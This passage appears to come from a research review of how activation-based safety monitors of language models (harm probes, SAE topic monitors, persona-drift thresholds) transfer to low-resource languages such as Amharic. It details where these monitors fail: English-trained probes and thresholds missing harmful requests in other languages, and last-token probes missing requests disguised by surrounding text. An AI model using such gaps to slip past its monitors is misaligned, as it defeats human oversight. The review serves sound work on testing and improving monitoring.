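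Poor translation could also blur the distinction between harmful and harmless prompts, since one word can decide whether an XSTest prompt is harmful. Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and measured how closely they matched the originals. The match was about equally close for Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese, but in Qwen the AUC fell by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. Translation quality is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, although a measure based on matching characters can miss an error in the one word that matters.

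The evidence on tokenization is mixed. Monitors tended to lose more accuracy in languages with more tokens per word (r = 0.59 in Qwen and 0.72 in Aya). But Qwen's tokenizer needs about as many tokens per English word for Hindi (5.3) as for Amharic (5.2), and the AUC fell by 0.069 in Hindi and 0.416 in Amharic. In Qwen, the correlation between resource level and the loss was 0.70 after the researchers accounted for translation quality, and 0.28 after they also accounted for token counts. With nine languages, they could not separate the effects of resource level and tokenization.

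### How far the findings conflict

Balani and Panda's data support the claim that a probe trained in English loses the distinction in low-resource languages, but not their broader conclusion that the representation of harm itself degrades. They did not train a probe on Amharic examples, so the model might still represent the distinction along another direction. Schwarz found this in English, where probes trained on the matched pairs recovered the distinction in all three models tested.

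The two results can both be true. A model's activations could indicate that an Amharic request concerns something dangerous, which is enough for the easy test, while an English-trained probe fails to tell a dangerous request from a safe one that resembles it. The findings conflict more directly over the remedy. A new threshold leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so it cannot raise the AUC. If the AUC on realistic requests is as low as Balani and Panda found, the calibration that Aziz and colleagues propose will not be enough, and either the monitor will need a new direction or the model will need more training. Testing the direction from the 23-language study on XSTest, alongside a probe trained in each language, would show which remedy is needed.

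Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, took a different approach. They studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using requests that native speakers had corrected and adapted to local culture. They computed the same difference of averages in each language, then measured how much of the English difference, r_en, was present in the other language's, r_lang:

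retained share = (r_en · r_lang) / (r_en · r_en)

The share was below 10% for nearly every combination of model and language. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%.

A model can still represent harm in a language where the retained share is low. As an invented example, suppose r_en is (4, 0) and r_lang is (0.4, 3). The retained share is 1.6 / 16, or 10%, yet harmful and safe requests are still far apart in the second language. An English probe would miss most of that difference, but a probe trained in the second language could use all of it.

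Some measured shares were negative, such as −7.4% for Amharic in Llama, which means harmful Amharic requests scored lower on the English direction than safe ones. This is hard to reconcile with the 23-language study, in which the AUC for Amharic was well above chance in every model. The studies used different requests, and Oppong and colleagues took their direction from English alone instead of from ten languages. For Llama, they also read layer 16 instead of layer 10.

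Oppong and colleagues suggest that the models encode the harmful concepts without passing them on to the refusal mechanism. They note that literal and culturally adapted versions of the harmful requests differed from the safe ones in nearly identical ways, with cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.996. But both differences subtract the same average of safe requests, and both sets of harmful requests cover the same subjects, so the similarity would probably be high even if the model represented only the subject. Better evidence is a coherent Swahili answer in which Mistral complied with a harmful request. The model evidently understood the request, though it may not have recognized it as harmful. Oppong and colleagues also warn that splitting Amharic words into many tokens probably distorts their measurements.

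Restoring refusals by steering also leaves open whether monitors work equally well across languages. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports that adding the English refusal direction made a model refuse harmful requests in Yoruba. Later layers evidently respond to the direction in Yoruba, but the experiment added it artificially, so the result cannot show that the requests had activated it on their own.

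Probes may transfer better across languages in newer and larger models, but *Geometric Representations of African Languages* found that transfer from English still varied by language and layer in Gemma 4 31B. Those probes did not target harm.

### Where in the text a probe reads

Most of these harm probes read a single activation, at the last token of the prompt. Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, tested such probes on three models in English. The probes detected about 95% of plainly harmful requests, but only 64% to 87% when other text surrounded and disguised the request. In every missed prompt where Doda could locate the original request, the probe gave a high score at the request's own tokens but not at the last token.

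Taking the highest score from any position does not solve the problem, because it also flagged every harmless XSTest prompt. A model of how the activations change over the whole prompt caught 90% to 95% of the prompts that the last-token probe missed. It flagged 6% to 15% of the harmless prompts, while the last-token probe flagged 23% to 36%.

Doda did not test other languages, and no published study seems to have compared probe positions across languages. Word order gives some reason to expect differences. In Turkish, Japanese, Hindi and Amharic, the verb usually comes at the end of the sentence, so a probe at an early position might come after "lock" but before the verb that shows whether the user wants to repair it or break it. A probe at the last token should work better in these languages, since it comes after the whole request and soon after the verb.

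Heavy splitting is less of a problem at the last position than it might seem. In a model's chat format, which Balani and Panda used, the last token is a formatting marker that is the same in every language, rather than a word fragment. The model still has to combine the fragments into words and carry their meaning to that position.

Splitting words into tokens matters more for probes that combine many positions. Schwarz kept the first 64 tokens of each request and took the maximum over positions. With Llama 3.1's tokenizer, 64 tokens cover about 53 English words but only five Amharic ones, so the same probe would cover little more than the opening of an Amharic request.

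Without such a limit, the extra tokens would make false alarms more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that each token of a harmless request independently has a 0.1% chance of setting off the alarm. A 20-word request takes about 24 tokens in English and 238 in Amharic, so the chance of a false alarm is 2.4% in English and 21% in Amharic.

### Topic monitoring with an SAE

A company may want to monitor a model's topics as well as its harmful outputs, for example to keep a billing assistant from drifting into legal advice. *Train on prefill, monitor at decode* (Mallagundla and Patel, 2026) presents TopicScope, a monitor that assigns one of seven business topics to each token as a model writes. It takes SAE features from the last ten layers of Gemma 3 1B or 4B and passes them to a small network that uses only the current and earlier tokens.

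Mallagundla and Patel trained and tested the monitor on 10,000 conversations written by GPT-5.6 Luna. When they chose 150 features per layer for how well they distinguished topics, its F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false detections, was 95% to 97%. The monitor also worked on text that Gemma wrote. Networks that used the raw activations were about as accurate, so the SAE mainly made the monitor smaller.

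The main experiments test only English. A monitor that keeps a fixed set of features chosen on English text would discard any feature needed only for Turkish, and some of the features it keeps might not respond to Turkish text, as happened with content features in Serbian. TopicScope has no label for "none of these". When the researchers inserted jokes and small talk, it mostly labelled them as general news. If its features did not respond to text in another language, it would still output a topic, and the company might not notice the failure.

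### What an English threshold does in another language

A monitor needs a threshold as well as a score, and developers often set the threshold on English data. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, show that such a threshold can transfer badly to other languages. They studied the direction that separates a model's normal behaviour as an assistant from its behaviour when it plays a role, such as a pirate or a prophet. Earlier work in English had proposed a minimum score along this direction. If an activation scores below the minimum, the developer raises its score to keep the model from drifting out of its assistant persona.

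Yoo and colleagues computed the direction separately in 31 languages in Qwen3 32B. Its cosine similarity to the English direction ranged from 0.911 in Spanish to 0.378 in Swahili, compared with 0.969 between two English runs. They also scored the model's normal state in each language along the English direction. English scored above the minimum and the other 30 languages scored below it, with low-resource languages generally furthest below. A monitor that used this minimum to detect drift would flag the model's average normal state in those 30 languages as suspicious.

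Yoo and colleagues also checked whether tokenization could explain the differences between languages. A language's share of web pages and its tokens per character both helped predict how similar its direction was to the English one. Only the share of web pages helped predict the direction's length, which reflects how far apart the normal and role-playing states are. They did not report the same check for the scores the threshold applies to, so the cause of the shift in those scores remains unknown.

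A downward shift has the opposite effect on a harm monitor, causing it to miss harmful requests. In an invented example, the scores of harmless and harmful requests each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. In English, harmless requests average 0 and harmful ones average 4. A threshold of 2.33 gives false alarms on 1% of harmless requests and detects 95% of harmful ones.

| Invented language | Average, harmless | Average, harmful | AUC | Detected with the English threshold | Detected with a new threshold (1% false alarms) |
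|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 4 | 0.998 | 95% | 95% |
| Scores shifted down | −2 | 2 | 0.998 | 37% | 95% |
| Scores shifted down and closer together | −2 | −0.5 | 0.86 | 0.2% | 20% |

In the language where scores have only shifted, the English threshold misses almost two thirds of harmful requests, although the AUC is as high as in English. It also produces almost no false alarms, so the developer would see no sign of the problem. Lowering the threshold to 0.33 fixes the problem completely.

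In the last language, a new threshold helps much less. Even with an AUC of 0.86, similar to many in the 23-language study, the monitor detects only one in five harmful requests at a 1% false-alarm rate. Real scores may not follow bell curves, so the exact figures will differ.

The same pattern occurs outside safety. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues, 2026) tests probes trained to predict whether a model would solve a maths problem, using languages including Swahili, Telugu and Turkish. Probes trained in English still ranked problems usefully in other languages, but their predicted probabilities became less accurate. Spreading the same number of training examples over ten languages reduced this error by 38% to 69%, depending on the model.

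In the 23-language study, Aziz and colleagues used one or two examples per class to balance two kinds of error on a test set. Setting a threshold that guarantees a low false-alarm rate takes more data. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, a developer needs about 300 independent harmless texts with no false alarm among them. These can be ordinary conversations, which are much easier to collect than harmful requests. But they must resemble the texts the monitor will check, so English conversations can't provide the guarantee for Amharic. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) notes that for monitors of AI agents, too, a guarantee on false alarms holds only if the calibration data and the later data come from the same distribution.

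### Monitors that read tokens

All the monitors above use probes, directions or SAE features. No published work appears to test a word-list monitor, or any other token-indexed monitor, across many languages.

The closest evidence comes from Yoo and colleagues, who used the J-lens to read the assistant direction of each language. When they approximated each direction with a few token directions, the first token chosen was an English noun such as "recommendations" or "policies" in 30 of the 31 languages. When they instead ranked all tokens by how well they matched the direction, the top token was always a recognisable word in the high- and medium-resource languages, but in five of the nine low-resource languages it was a single letter, a punctuation mark or blank. The logit lens returned nothing interpretable in any language.

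The J-lens returned mostly English words for the other languages too, so a lack of Burmese or Swahili tokens cannot be the direct cause. The directions in low-resource languages were shorter, so noise may have affected them more. A fixed word list would still have worked better in some languages than in others. "Assistance", for example, was among the top ten tokens in only 21 of the 31 languages.

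These readings come from one averaged direction per language and don't cover individual conversations, thresholds or false alarms. A proper test could set a threshold in English for the score that measures awareness of being tested, then count the alarms on translations of the same prompts. If a probe trained in each language still detected the awareness where the word list did not, the problem would be in the monitor rather than the model.
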